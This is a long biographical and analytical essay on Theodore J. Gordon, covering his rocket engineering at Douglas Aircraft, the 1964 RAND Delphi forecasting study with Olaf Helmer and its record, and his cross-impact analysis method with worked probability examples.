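# Theodore J. Gordon: from aerospace engineering to futures research

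## Engineering at Douglas Aircraft and the first books, 1952–1968

Theodore Jay "Ted" Gordon (1930–2024) was an American aerospace engineer who spent the second and longer part of his working life on futures research, the systematic study of possible and probable futures to inform present decisions. In the 1960s and 1970s many people called it futurology. Gordon both projected current political, economic, social and technological trends to a chosen date and built models of several alternative futures to compare them, the two approaches Buchan (1972) described in *Thinking about the future*.

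His career in outline:

- 1952–1968: engineer at Douglas Aircraft, a Californian aircraft and missile maker
- 1963–64: fifty-year forecasting study with Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- 1968: helps to found the Institute for the Future, a non-profit
- 1971: starts The Futures Group, a consulting firm, and runs it for 20 years
- 1996: co-founds the Millennium Project, an international think tank
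- 30 January 2024: dies at home in Old Lyme, Connecticut, aged 93

The founding dates come from *Remembering Ted Gordon* (Cleghorn, 2024), a tribute from the company that absorbed The Futures Group. Most published accounts of Gordon's engineering years likewise come from organisations he founded or from family and friends. They agree on the broad outline but differ on some important details, such as which rocket stage he worked on.

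Gordon's education is undisputed, though few details are available. The Millennium Project's official biography, *Theodore J. Gordon*, lists degrees in aeronautical engineering from Louisiana State University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, without dates. Ethical Markets, which appointed Gordon to its advisory board, published the same sentence about his degrees while he was alive, so he presumably approved it.

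### Thor and the Moon shot of October 1958

Gordon's early reputation came from launching rockets, above all the Thor, an intermediate-range missile. Douglas signed the development contract in December 1955 and delivered the first production missile to Cape Canaveral, Florida, in October 1956. According to *Thor Rocket*, no American missile had gone from conception to delivery faster. But the first four test launches, beginning on 25 January 1957, all failed. The launch site was small. *The 6555th*, a history of the Air Force unit that tested missiles at the Cape, lists a blockhouse, one finished pad, one half-finished pad and an assembly building at the time of the first test.

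In 1958 the Air Force added two stages to the Thor rocket and aimed it at the Moon. *An Unnumbered Pioneer* (Marcus, 2007), a history in the spaceflight quarterly *Quest*, explains that the Earth and Moon were suitably positioned on only four days a month, when the launch window lasted at most 35 minutes. A crew that missed the window had to wait 28 days. Engineers set each Thor's roll programme, which turned the rocket onto its heading, in advance for a particular day. Because the window was so short, they made no provision for correcting the path after a delay.

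The crews therefore needed a countdown that ended on time. In earlier countdowns, every delay pushed the launch back by the same amount. For the Moon shots, the planners fixed the launch time and scheduled idle periods before it, called built-in holds. This practice was new in 1958, though it is ordinary now. If a check overran by five minutes, the crew could shorten the next hold by five minutes and still launch on time.

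The first attempt, on 17 August 1958, lasted 73.6 seconds. Engineers had traced two earlier losses to the Thor's turbopump, which forces propellant into the engine, and the Air Force general in charge, Bernard Schriever, had to choose between grounding the missile for several months and risking another failure. Marcus puts the risk at one in seven, based on two failures in fourteen flights. That count must leave out some of the failed tests of early 1957, so the missile's full record was worse. Schriever chose to launch, and a bearing worked out of the turbopump and destroyed the rocket.

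Pioneer 1 followed on Thor number 130, lifting off at 4:42 in the morning on 11 October 1958, 13 seconds late. The first stage climbed about 2.5 degrees too steeply, a fault the Air Force later blamed on the autopilot. An accelerometer meant to stop the second-stage engine at the right speed stopped it too early, with some ten seconds of fuel left and the rocket about 200 feet per second too slow. The worst error came at the next separation. For sound structural reasons, engineers had mounted a support beam off-centre at the front of the second stage. When the third stage fired against it, the beam deflected the thrust and knocked the third stage about 15 degrees out of line.

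At burnout the probe was moving roughly 500 feet per second, or about 1.4 per cent, slower than the 35,206 it needed. Controllers fired all eight of its small correction rockets, which added about 160 feet per second. The probe rose around a third of the way to the Moon, then fell back and entered the atmosphere over the southern Pacific on 13 October. An attempt to fire its last rocket by radio failed because the batteries were too cold to supply enough current to receive the command. The bad separation had turned the probe's unpainted parts towards the Sun, and its temperature had dropped.

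Still, no earlier probe had gone nearly as far, and three of the four main experiments worked. The fourth, a camera, depended on that last rocket. The most useful result came from Pioneer's ion counter, which measured the radiation that the physicist James Van Allen had recently discovered around the Earth. It recorded a peak of 10 roentgens an hour at an altitude of 10,000 km, then a decline to nothing measurable above 29,000 km. The radiation therefore lay in a belt with an outer edge, and a crew on its way to the Moon could pass through it. The counter may have leaked before launch, so the true intensity could have been up to twice as high, but a leak would not have changed the position of the edge. A dust detector registered only 11 light impacts in the first nine hours. Above 80,000 km, the magnetometer found a stronger magnetic field than theory predicted, and scientists could not determine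 why from a single flight.

Gordon's own role that morning is unclear. In a note on a used copy of Gordon and Scheer's *First into Outer Space*, the Maryland bookseller Ground Zero Books describes him as the Douglas engineer who "fired" missile 130. Marcus, however, names two other men as directing launch operations, with a crew of 40: George Mueller of Space Technology Laboratories, the contractor that ran the lunar project, and Donald Latham, an Air Force lieutenant.

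Both accounts can be right. Douglas built the Thor, so a Douglas engineer could naturally have run the booster's part of the countdown and given the firing command while Mueller and Latham were responsible for the whole mission. If so, the Millennium Project's description of Gordon as "in charge of the launch" of early missiles and space vehicles is fair for the missile but overstates his role in the Moon shot. This is a reconstruction, though, and the bookseller's note is weak support for it. The note also describes missile 130 as the first to reach outer space, but by Marcus's count Pioneer 1 was the world's eighth space mission.

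Gordon worked for Douglas, not NASA. LymeLine's *Death Announced of Theodore "Ted" Gordon of Old Lyme* (2024) calls him a former chief engineer at NASA in its headline, but the obituary itself describes him as the aircraft company's launch control officer for the "fledgling NASA space program". That description is also slightly inaccurate, because the Air Force ran the Thor launches before NASA took over civilian space missions. The takeover came only ten days before Pioneer 1 flew, and the rocket still had "USAF" painted on its side.

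### The S-IV and its hydrogen

Gordon's next job was on the Saturn, the family of large rockets that NASA developed under Wernher von Braun and later used for the Apollo Moon landings. Douglas built the upper stage. The chapter *From the S-IV to the S-IVB*, in Roger Bilstein's history *Stages to Saturn*, describes how the company got the work. Eleven firms bid in early 1960 for a stage called the S-IV. The evaluators rated Convair slightly higher than Douglas on technical competence but lower on business and management. NASA's administrator, T. Keith Glennan, picked Douglas in May, largely because Convair was already building the Centaur, another hydrogen-fuelled stage, and he did not want one company to own the technology.

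Hydrogen mattered because weight multiplies in a rocket. The lower stages have to lift every pound the top stage carries, which takes more fuel, and they have to lift that fuel too. Douglas engineers calculated that the Moon version of the Saturn would need 50 pounds of rocket at liftoff for each pound sent towards the Moon. The ratio would have been a good deal worse if the upper stages had burned kerosene, as the boosters of the day did, because liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen gives more push per pound of propellant.

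Hydrogen's drawback is its bulk. In the later S-IVB, for which Bilstein gives figures, the hydrogen weighed 18,000 kg and the oxygen 87,200 kg, yet the hydrogen filled about three and a half times the volume. The designers put the large hydrogen tank in front and the compact oxygen tank behind it, next to the engines, so the hydrogen pipes only had to run around the oxygen tank. With the order reversed, long oxygen pipes would have had to pass either through the much colder hydrogen, with insulation, or down the outside of the stage. Either route would have made the stage heavier.

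Much of the S-IV's structure came from the Thor. Douglas used the same aluminium alloy and the same method of milling a waffle pattern of ribs into the inside of the tank wall, so that a thin wall could support itself. The Centaur's tank, by contrast, collapsed without internal pressure. The S-IV flew six times, all successfully, as the second stage of the Saturn I between January 1964 and July 1965.

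The S-IVB succeeded the S-IV. Douglas got the contract without competition, after NASA approved the choice in December 1961. The new stage was wider and had one large engine, which could restart in space, in place of six small ones. It flew as the second stage of the Saturn IB and the third stage of the Saturn V, where it put the Apollo craft into orbit and then fired again to send it to the Moon.

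### Chief engineer of what?

Gordon's official biography describes him as chief engineer of the "McDonnell Douglas Saturn S-IV space vehicle", in charge of a department of 3,000. *A great gentle Giant has left us* (Glenn, 2024) instead describes him as manager of the Saturn's third stage, the one that went to the Moon. Jerome Glenn co-founded the Millennium Project with Gordon and knew him for half a century, but his description doesn't match the biography's. The third stage that went to the Moon was the S-IVB, and the S-IV never flew on an Apollo Moon mission.

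The S-IV is more likely. That claim is more specific, and Glenn's own chronology favours it, because he places the Saturn job before Gordon's work with RAND, which began in 1963. By then the S-IV was nearly ready to fly, whereas NASA received its first flight-ready S-IVB only in 1965. A tribute could also easily have replaced the forgotten S-IV with the famous S-IVB. Gordon may well have worked on both, since Douglas designed the S-IVB while still building the S-IV.

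The biography's use of the name McDonnell Douglas is an anachronism, since McDonnell and Douglas merged in 1967, after the S-IV's last flight. *Operational Experiences on the Saturn V S-IVB Stage* (Bauer, 1968) dates the start of the S-IV programme to 1960 and refers to the Huntington Beach plant as "now" the McDonnell Douglas headquarters. The biography probably uses the later name because readers would know it.

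Two other men at Douglas are also described as chief engineers. A Douglas advertisement of about 1960, *Missile is space veteran at the age of three*, names Robert Johnson as chief engineer for missile and space systems. *The Saturn Rocket Family*, on a website honouring Maxwell Hunter, describes Hunter as chief engineer of space systems, responsible for engineering all of Douglas's space work, including the S-IVB. These titles are not evidence that Gordon was a chief engineer, but they need not contradict that claim either. A large contractor could easily have had one chief engineer for the division, another for its space work and a third for a single stage, which is the level at which the official biography places Gordon.

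The figure of 3,000 people always comes from the same circle, and some accounts exaggerate what those people did. The official biography describes a department working on one stage. The obituary on LymeLine, and Cleghorn in almost the same words, describe a team that "developed the Saturn launch vehicle". Douglas had no such team; it built only the upper stage, to requirements set by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The biography's claim may be accurate, but no independent record confirms it. Gordon could have cleared this up in his memoirs. Claudio Antonini, a colleague who contributed to The Millennium Project's *In Loving Memory of Ted Gordon*, had asked him in 2023 to write them, but did not know whether he had.

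### Planning for rockets nobody had ordered

The evidence for Gordon's last post at Douglas is stronger. The Millennium Project gives his title as director of Advanced Space Stations and Planetary Systems, the division's advanced design group, and the University of Alabama in Huntsville holds papers from those years that are consistent with that title.

*Uses of Saturn* (Gordon, 1965) argued that the Moon landing would leave the country with an "immense backlog" of technology, launch facilities and rocket power. Properly used, these would meet the needs of exploration in Earth orbit, on the Moon and among the planets for years afterwards. *High Energy Missions for Saturn* (Gordon and Wheeler, 1966) added that the money was already spent, so more missions would spread the cost. It also described a way to send heavier payloads beyond Earth orbit. If a Saturn V carries less payload, its S-IVB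 reaches orbit with propellant to spare, and in the extreme case it arrives full. A different rocket can then bring up the payload and attach it. Gordon and Wheeler calculated that a full S-IVB in orbit could push about 160,000 pounds (73 metric tons) to escape velocity with no improvement to either rocket. NASA had planned to send 44 metric tons towards the Moon in a single launch. *Opportunities for European Payloads on the Saturn Vehicle* offered the rocket to European experimenters.

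Douglas stood to gain from this, since more Saturns meant more S-IVBs. Bromberg (1966), from the same division, also made the case in *Extensions of Saturn*, which surveyed much the same missions. Douglas paid for that work out of its own research budget. Gordon's papers are more fairly read as an able statement of the company's position than as a personal vision.

These forecasts have held up poorly, although the hardware could probably have done what Gordon said. Apart from the Apollo Moon programme, the Saturns launched little more than the Skylab space station, its crews and the American spacecraft for a joint flight with the Soviet Union, and the last one flew in 1975. Gordon and his colleagues had worked out what the rockets could do, but had largely assumed that the country would keep wanting it done.

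### Three books

St. Martin's Press published three books by Gordon while he was at Douglas. *First into outer space* (1959) is a 197-page account of the Pioneer 1 flight, with illustrations and a glossary for the general reader. Gordon wrote it with Julian Scheer, a newspaper reporter who had covered the early space programme and became NASA's head of public affairs in 1963. "Outer space" in the title must mean deep space, since satellites had been orbiting the Earth for a year before Pioneer flew.

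In his second book, *The Future*, Gordon (1965) turned from a past flight to the much larger subject of events that had not yet happened. The 184-page book came out a year after the RAND study, so he already had experience asking experts for dates and probabilities. Judith Merril, the science fiction writer and anthologist, reviewed it in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in November 1966, according to a bibliographic record (Merril, 1966).

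*Ideas in conflict* (1966) is longer, at 272 pages, ten of them notes. Libraries shelve it with the philosophy and theory of science, so it was not a second book of predictions. Zhouying Jin of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in a tribute published by The Millennium Project, gives the same years for the second and third books. (The agreement is worth having mainly because the catalogue records support it. Jin's tribute also has Gordon dying in 2014.)

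Gordon seems to have changed profession gradually. He was already consulting for RAND in 1963, five years before he left Douglas. A simple explanation for the overlap is that the two jobs had a lot in common. A designer of space stations has to guess what governments will want, and what engineers will be able to build, ten or fifteen years ahead. Glenn instead attributes the overlap to RAND's origin as a Douglas project, but RAND became independent in 1948, four years before Gordon joined Douglas, so that connection can't explain much. The year he left, 1968, Gordon also held a visiting post as Regents Professor at the UCLA business school.

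## The 1964 forecasting study with Olaf Helmer

Gordon began his forecasting work with Olaf Helmer, a German-born mathematician and logician who had been at RAND since the 1940s. In 1963 and 1964 the two men asked 82 people what the next fifty years would bring, and in September 1964 they published the answers in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). They explained that much of RAND's advice depended on assumptions about the distant future, and that they had found a "near-vacuum" of tested methods for making them. Gordon took part as a consultant. How he and Helmer met is unclear.

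### Delphi before Gordon

Gordon and Helmer used Delphi, a survey of experts in several rounds. Each expert answers alone, then sees a summary of the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Anonymity is meant to keep people from deferring to a senior or eloquent colleague, or sticking to an opinion because they have already stated it in public, as often happens in committees.

The Delphi method predates Gordon's 1964 study with Helmer. RAND staff started on it in the late 1940s, according to Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). The 1964 report itself cites a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Helmer, which describes a trial from the early 1950s in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher made the theoretical case for the method in 1959, arguing that in a field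 with no reliable theory to predict from, expert judgement is legitimate evidence if it is collected carefully. *Has Futurism Failed?*, by Rejeski and Olson, wrongly states that Gordon and Helmer introduced the method in 1964 and that they used more than 100 experts.

### Six panels and four questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, 35 worked at RAND and 7 more were RAND consultants, so just over half had ties to the organisation running the study. Engineers (20) and physical scientists (17) outnumbered social scientists (9). The respondents also included five writers, among them Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

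Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel's went as follows:

1. The first asked members to list inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Their answers boiled down to 49 items.
2. The second asked them to divide 100 points of probability for each item among several periods. From each person's answer the team worked out the year by which the item had an even chance of happening.
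3. The third announced that the panel broadly agreed on 10 items and invited objections. It also returned 17 of the other 39, and asked anyone far from the majority to give a reason.
4. The fourth set out the majority's opinion and the minority's reasons on the items still in dispute, and asked for new dates.

The team summarised each set of dates by its median, the year that splits the estimates in half, and its quartile range, which spans the middle half of the estimates. For reliable weather forecasts, a quarter of the panel gave a date before 1972, half before 1975, and a quarter after 1988, so the median was 1975 and the quartile range was 1972–1988. The range measures how much the experts disagreed, and does not mean that the event has an even chance of falling inside it.

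### A machine with an IQ above 150

The automation panel first considered "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", which is hard to date because people could disagree about whether it had happened. For the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer replaced this item with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The panel's median forecast for the new item was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985–2025.

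In the last round, Gordon and Helmer added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They also reported a minority opinion that the machine would arrive within 20 years because problems such as general pattern recognition would have been solved by then. The median moved in that direction, to 1990, and the range narrowed from 40 years to 16 (1984–2000).

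Gordon and Helmer offered these figures as an example of the effect of clearer wording. That is plausible, but the clarification also made the task easier, because a machine no longer had to understand anything in the ordinary sense. The minority turned out to be wrong. Pattern recognition remained an obstacle for computers for decades, and no machine in 2000 could have taken the test.

The language models of 2025 and 2026 can read questions in English, with diagrams, and the best of them do far better than the average person on IQ tests. An exact score of 150 means little for people or machines, because fewer than one person in a thousand scores that high, so test makers have few cases for setting the scale. But judging by the much harder examinations that models now pass, the machine the panel forecast exists, roughly 35 years after the median date.

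The science panel agreed that computers would not become the main source of intelligence on Earth within 50 years, if ever. That period ended in 2013, and the panel was right that it would not happen by then. It was sensible to treat high test scores and general superiority as different things, but the two forecasts came from different panels, and nobody seems to have compared them.

Both panels also estimated when a direct link between a brain and a computer would extend a person's intelligence. There was little agreement within either panel. The science panel's median was 2020, with a quartile range from 1990 to never, and the automation panel's was 2010, with a range from 1985 to 2600. Implants now let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they do not increase intelligence.

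The automation panel was too pessimistic about jobs. It expected automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the workforce by the late 1970s. Almost all the panelists thought the resulting unemployment would be very serious, and a third foresaw social upheaval. Most believed that countermeasures would prevent the worst. They rated creating new kinds of employment and retraining highest, and laws protecting household and service jobs from machines lowest. Gordon and Helmer went further than most of their panel and suggested that earning a living might become "a privilege". But American employment grew by more than a third between 1964 and 1979. One respondent had objected that technology and the level of employment were unrelated, and that change was no faster than it had been for a century.

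The automation panel also expected its high-IQ machine before newspapers that people could receive and print at home.

### How the other forecasts turned out

These six forecasts all had a clear median date and quartile range:

| Forecast | Median date | Quartile range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Working by 1969 |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station yet |
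| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | No |
| Propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | No |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | No |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear success of gene therapy in 2000 |

The space panel did well while it had a timetable to follow, but its forecasts for later years were badly wrong. Its median date for a Moon landing fell between 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. The panel also expected a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed Mars landing by 2000. It assumed, as Gordon had in his papers on the Saturn rocket, that governments would keep paying for spaceflight.

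The panel's population forecast was too low. It expected 4.3 billion people in 1984, 5.1 billion in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The actual population was about 6.1 billion in 2000 and passed 8 billion in 2022. Simply assuming growth of 2 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have given a more accurate figure of 6.4 billion for 2000. The panel had assumed that birth control would spread quickly, although its members disagreed about this more than about anything else affecting the total. Gordon and Helmer were suspicious of the forecast at the time, and wondered whether the panel would have remained so optimistic after another round or two.

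*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own retrospective, is more favorable, counting artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation among the successes. The contraceptive pill is a weak example, since it had been on sale in the United States since 1960. Bauman also attributes two of the oddest ideas, control of gravity and the breeding of intelligent animals for menial work, to single experts, but both were group results. The science panel's median date was 2020 for the animals and in the second half of the 21st century for gravity control. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the panel had not rejected gravity control outright.

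The war panel put the chance of another major war at 10 per cent within ten years and about 20 per cent within 25 years. No such war came, as the panel thought likely, but one outcome can't show whether the 10 per cent estimate was accurate. Members thought a major war was much more likely to result from the escalation of a political crisis (45 per cent) or a minor war (37 per cent) than from a surprise attack (7 per cent).

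Their answers also show how a median can mislead. When members were asked to suppose that governments vigorously pursued the measures they favoured, the median of their estimates for the ten-year period fell by 75 per cent, but the median reduction by individual members was only 25 per cent. The two figures are consistent, because a group's median can fall by much more than its typical member's estimate does.

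### What the study showed about forecasting

When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the quartile range of the answers usually shrank, to about 5/8 of its original width. The automation panel converged least, to 0.73 of the original width, and the science panel most, to 0.60.

They also found a simple rule for how disagreement grows as the forecast date gets further away. If the median date is x years away, the quartile range is on average about x years wide. The median falls about a third of the way through the range, which runs from roughly 2x/3 to 5x/3 years ahead. For an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years after 1964, the range runs from 1988 to 2024. By this rule, the range for the IQ machine, whose median date was 26 years away, should have been about 26 years. The panel's forecast for the machine was wrong, but its range was only 16 years, which means the members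 agreed more closely than usual.

The time within which respondents thought an event 90 per cent likely was typically 1.8 times the time within which they gave it an even chance. If they gave an event an even chance of happening by 1984, 20 years ahead, they would typically think it 90 per cent likely by 2000, 36 years ahead.

### Can a published forecast still be right?

One panellist objected that forecasting was circular, because publishing the probability of an event would change that probability. If RAND announced that the Soviet Union was about to win the race to the Moon, for example, the United States might redouble its efforts and win.

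Gordon and Helmer replied with a short mathematical argument. Let x be the probability that the forecasters announce, and let f(x) be the probability of the event after the announcement. If nobody pays attention to the forecast, f(x) is constant. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, f(x) rises with x, and if it is self-defeating, f(x) falls. The forecasters need to announce a value for which f(x) = x, so that the event's probability after the announcement matches the forecast.

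Suppose that announcing a probability x makes the true probability f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x. Announcing 80 per cent would lower the true probability to 32 per cent, and announcing zero would leave it at 80 per cent. Announcing 50 per cent would make it 0.8 − 0.3, or 50 per cent, which matches the forecast. This is the point where the graph of f crosses the diagonal. Gordon and Helmer claimed that a self-defeating forecast has exactly one such point and that a self-fulfilling forecast has at least one.

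The argument answers the charge of circularity, but it assumes that the public's reaction changes without sudden jumps as the forecast rises, which Gordon and Helmer did not state. If people ignore any warning up to 50 per cent and panic at anything higher, f(x) might drop from 0.8 to 0.2 at that point, and then no consistent forecast exists. A self-fulfilling forecast can have several consistent values, in which case the forecasters partly choose the outcome. The proof also does not help anyone find x, because that requires knowing how the public will react. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon had published a similar but more detailed treatment of election forecasts in 1954.

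### The authors' own criticisms

Gordon and Helmer were frank about the study's weaknesses. The worst was probably turnover. In five of the six panels, about a fifth of the members or fewer answered all four questionnaires, and in every panel more than a third answered only one. Some of the measured convergence may therefore have come from different people answering, and not from people changing their minds. The two-month gaps made this worse. (Gordon's much later Real-Time Delphi did away with separate rounds.)

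Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous. For some, panellists had to give a date for a development that could only be gradual, such as the spread of a drug. Panellists also answered questions outside their expertise, and volunteers from other panels diluted the expertise further. One respondent would have preferred a single expert to several "diluted by a multitude" of guessers. Gordon and Helmer preferred to remedy this by having people rate their own competence on each question.

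Gordon and Helmer partly accepted the complaint that medians hide the view of a lone dissenter who may be right. Delphi is supposed to let dissenters make their case, but the team had not pressed them hard enough for reasons or let others criticise those reasons. The study had no panel on international relations, and it could not foresee real surprises. It also treated events one at a time, a limitation that cross-impact analysis later addressed.

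Their general defence was that planners have to guess about the distant future anyway, and that most of these faults are at least as bad when officials rely on casual opinion.

### Sackman's attack and the replies

Delphi spread quickly, with hundreds of studies by 1974. That year RAND published a severe, Air Force-funded critique by Harold Sackman, one of its own researchers. Sackman had examined about 150 publications on Delphi and related work, and he judged the method by American psychologists' standards for tests and questionnaires.

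Delphi met almost none of these standards. Researchers rarely defined an expert or drew a proper sample, and they seldom reported margins of error. Sackman complained that Gordon and Helmer's "classic" study had offered little beyond medians, quartiles and some scatter plots. Once panellists have seen the group's answers, their judgements are no longer independent, so agreement in later rounds may just be conformity. The people who drop out may also be the ones who disagree. In one study, they had been more critical than those who stayed. Sackman also cited evidence that experts often forecast no better than laymen. The report concluded that institutions should stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally.

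Sackman recorded several objections from Delphi's defenders. Some said that Delphi was not a psychological test, so the standards did not apply. Others said that a tool needs no fresh validation for each use. Sackman answered that a ruler works the same for anyone, whereas a questionnaire's results depend on who answers it and under what conditions. His answer seems right, and it applies directly to the 1964 panels. Defenders also cited experiments in which groups had estimated facts from almanacs fairly well, but estimating known facts is a poor test of forecasting.

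The defenders had a better case on reliability than Sackman allowed. Two panels had dated the same 55 events, and the differences between their medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Sackman took this to mean that a median could be off by seven years either way, but the standard deviation combines the errors of both panels. If the panels were equally reliable, each median would usually fall within about five years of the average median from similar panels. That is respectable for events up to 20 years away, although two panels can agree and both be wrong.

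The larger disagreement was about what to compare Delphi with. Sackman measured it against well-designed questionnaires and explicitly did not compare it with other forecasting methods, such as extending trends or writing scenarios. He also conceded that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. Joseph Coates, an American specialist in technology assessment, replied in 1975 that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was a way to improve deliberation, not to establish facts.

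*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, defends long-range forecasts on similar grounds and proposes judging them by whether they help planners tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. The 1964 study has a mixed record on that test. Its wide ranges for brain–computer links were a fair warning that nobody knew the answer, but its narrow range for the IQ machine would have misled anyone who planned around it.

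## The Institute for the Future and The Futures Group

After the 1964 study, Helmer wanted a permanent organisation to do the same kind of work for the public. In May 1966 he and several colleagues circulated a prospectus. They proposed to explore the possible futures of the United States and the world, decide which were desirable, and look for ways to make those more likely.

The Institute for the Future opened in 1968. Its founders were Helmer, Gordon, Frank Davidson, Paul Baran and Arnold Kramish, and the Ford Foundation gave it a grant. SourceWatch's *Institute for the Future* also lists RAND, the Russell Sage Foundation, the Meyer Foundation and the Conference Board as early supporters, though their "active interest and support" may not have included money. The founding articles, which the institute still quotes, call for tools to deal with social and economic questions "before they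 become tomorrow's critical problems".

The Institute began in Middletown, Connecticut, and moved its headquarters to Menlo Park, California, in 1970. Helmer kept the Middletown office going until 1973. Zhouying Jin, in a tribute to Gordon, places the founding in Silicon Valley, and Rejeski and Olson place it in San Francisco. But Cleghorn remembers Gordon moving his family back to the East Coast to start the Institute, and one of its first reports, in 1969, was on long-range forecasting for the state of Connecticut.

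Gordon never ran the Institute. Davidson led it first, then Helmer, then Roy Amara from 1971. After the founding, Gordon mostly did research. He co-wrote the Connecticut report and two 1970 reports on a method he had been working on since before the Institute opened.

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis, which Gordon devised because the 1964 study had treated events one at a time, started as a game. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalled that he and Helmer designed *Future* for Kaiser Aluminum, which gave away thousands of copies. (He also recalled that the occasion was the company's 100th anniversary, but Kaiser Aluminum dated from 1946.)

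Each card in the game described an event and gave its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read its effects on other events. For example, event 12 might become 10 per cent more likely and event 53 might become 15 per cent less likely. Players could also invest in an event to improve its chances. Sometimes the best investment was in a different event that would help to bring about the one they wanted.

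In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program at UCLA and published the method in the journal *Futures*. Schindler (1979), an American naval officer, restates their procedure in detail in the thesis *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*.

Gordon and Hayward first listed events from published work, interviews and their own ideas, and gave each a probability and a date. They then made a matrix with a row and a column for every event. In each cell they recorded whether the row event would make the column event more or less likely, and how strongly. They also marked the pairs in which one event had to come first.

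Suppose an event has probability P of happening within t years, and another event happens in year m. The new probability is:

P′ = P + kS × (t − m)/t × P(1 − P)

Here k is +1 if the second event makes the first more likely and −1 if it makes the first less likely, and S is the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1. The fraction (t − m)/t gives more weight to earlier events. The factor P(1 − P) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Schindler writes the same equation as aP² + (1 − a)P, but he seems to have the signs reversed, because a positive value of a lowers the probability.

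Suppose event B has a 40 per cent chance of happening within ten years. Event A happens in year 2 and makes B more likely, with a strength of 0.5. The new probability of B is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 49.6 per cent. If A had made B less likely with the same strength, B's probability would have fallen to 30.4 per cent.

The computer worked through the list, using a random number to decide whether each event happened. If an event happened, the program adjusted the probabilities of the events still undecided; otherwise it left them unchanged. It repeated the process 1,000 times, and the share of runs in which an event happened became its revised probability. If A has a 50 per cent chance and is always decided first, it happens in about 500 runs. B then happens in about 248 of those and in 200 of the rest, so its revised probability is 44.8 per cent.

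Gordon and Hayward tried the program on a past decision, the deployment of the Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport. Among the transport events, fast underground trains gained most from the other changes on the list. They also tested policies by raising the probability of an event, as if a government had paid for it, and running the matrix again. They had made all the estimates themselves, though, so these trials showed that the program worked and not that it could forecast. (Nearly sixty years later, most high-speed trains still run above ground.)

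They acknowledged that they had chosen the formula's shape largely for convenience and had little reason to think that strength and timing acted so simply. Selwyn Enzer, who worked with Gordon at the Institute, found that under this formula an event with a 5 per cent chance can never rise above 9.75 per cent, however much another event helps it. That is a serious fault in a method meant to capture breakthroughs, which can make an unlikely invention almost inevitable.

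Enzer also objected that the program took no account of events that failed to happen. In the example above, B's probability rose whenever A happened but did not fall when A didn't. If the expert who gave B a 40 per cent chance had already allowed for A, the program counted A's effect twice.

### When the estimates contradict each other

The main objection to cross-impact analysis is that people's estimates may not fit together. Suppose experts give event N a 50 per cent chance and event M a 60 per cent chance. In 100 imagined futures, N happens in 50 and M in 60, so both must happen in at least 10. The experts therefore can't also claim that M would make N impossible. Gordon worked out the limits for any such pair:

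(P(N) − 1 + P(M)) / P(M) ≤ P(N if M happens) ≤ P(N) / P(M)

In this case the probability of N if M happens must lie between 17 and 83 per cent. If an answer falls outside the limits, the experts have to change one of their estimates. Gordon thought that what they learned by doing so was one of the method's main benefits.

Later versions also replaced the 1968 formula with odds, the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. In one of Gordon's examples, event 1 has a 25 per cent chance, or odds of 0.33. If event 2 happens, this rises to 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5, so event 2 multiplies the odds by 4.5. Because event 2 has a 40 per cent chance, the probability of event 1 without it has to be (0.25 − 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.60, or 1.7 per cent. The program now lowers the probability of event 1 when event 2 doesn't happen, so the two cases average out at the original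 25 per cent, which deals with both of Enzer's complaints.

It doesn't remove every contradiction, and Gordon's own worked example, about the chemical industry, contains one. In the example, declining returns on conventional research have a 20 per cent chance and a shift to research by computer has a 25 per cent chance. In his matrix, declining returns raise the chance of computer research to 50 per cent, while computer research cuts the chance of declining returns to 5 per cent. Both figures are within his limits, but the first implies a 10 per cent chance that both events happen (0.20 × 0.50), and the second implies a 1.25 per cent chance (0.25 × 0.05).

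The two figures make sense as statements about causes. Poor returns would push companies towards computers, and computers would then improve the returns. But Gordon's question, "If event x occurs, what is the new probability of event y?", is easily read as a question about causes, while his limits apply to ordinary conditional probabilities. An expert who considers the order of the events can therefore give sensible answers that break the rules of probability, which don't depend on that order.

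The random order used in the runs causes another problem. When Gordon made increased government intervention in innovation certain and ran the matrix again, the chance of declining returns rose from 20 to 29 per cent, but the matrix gave 40 per cent for that case. This is probably because in about half the runs the program had already determined whether returns would decline before it reached government intervention. Halving the effects in the matrix reproduces all the other changes in his two tests to within about a percentage point. A planner who relied on the 29 per cent would have underestimated the effect of the policy.

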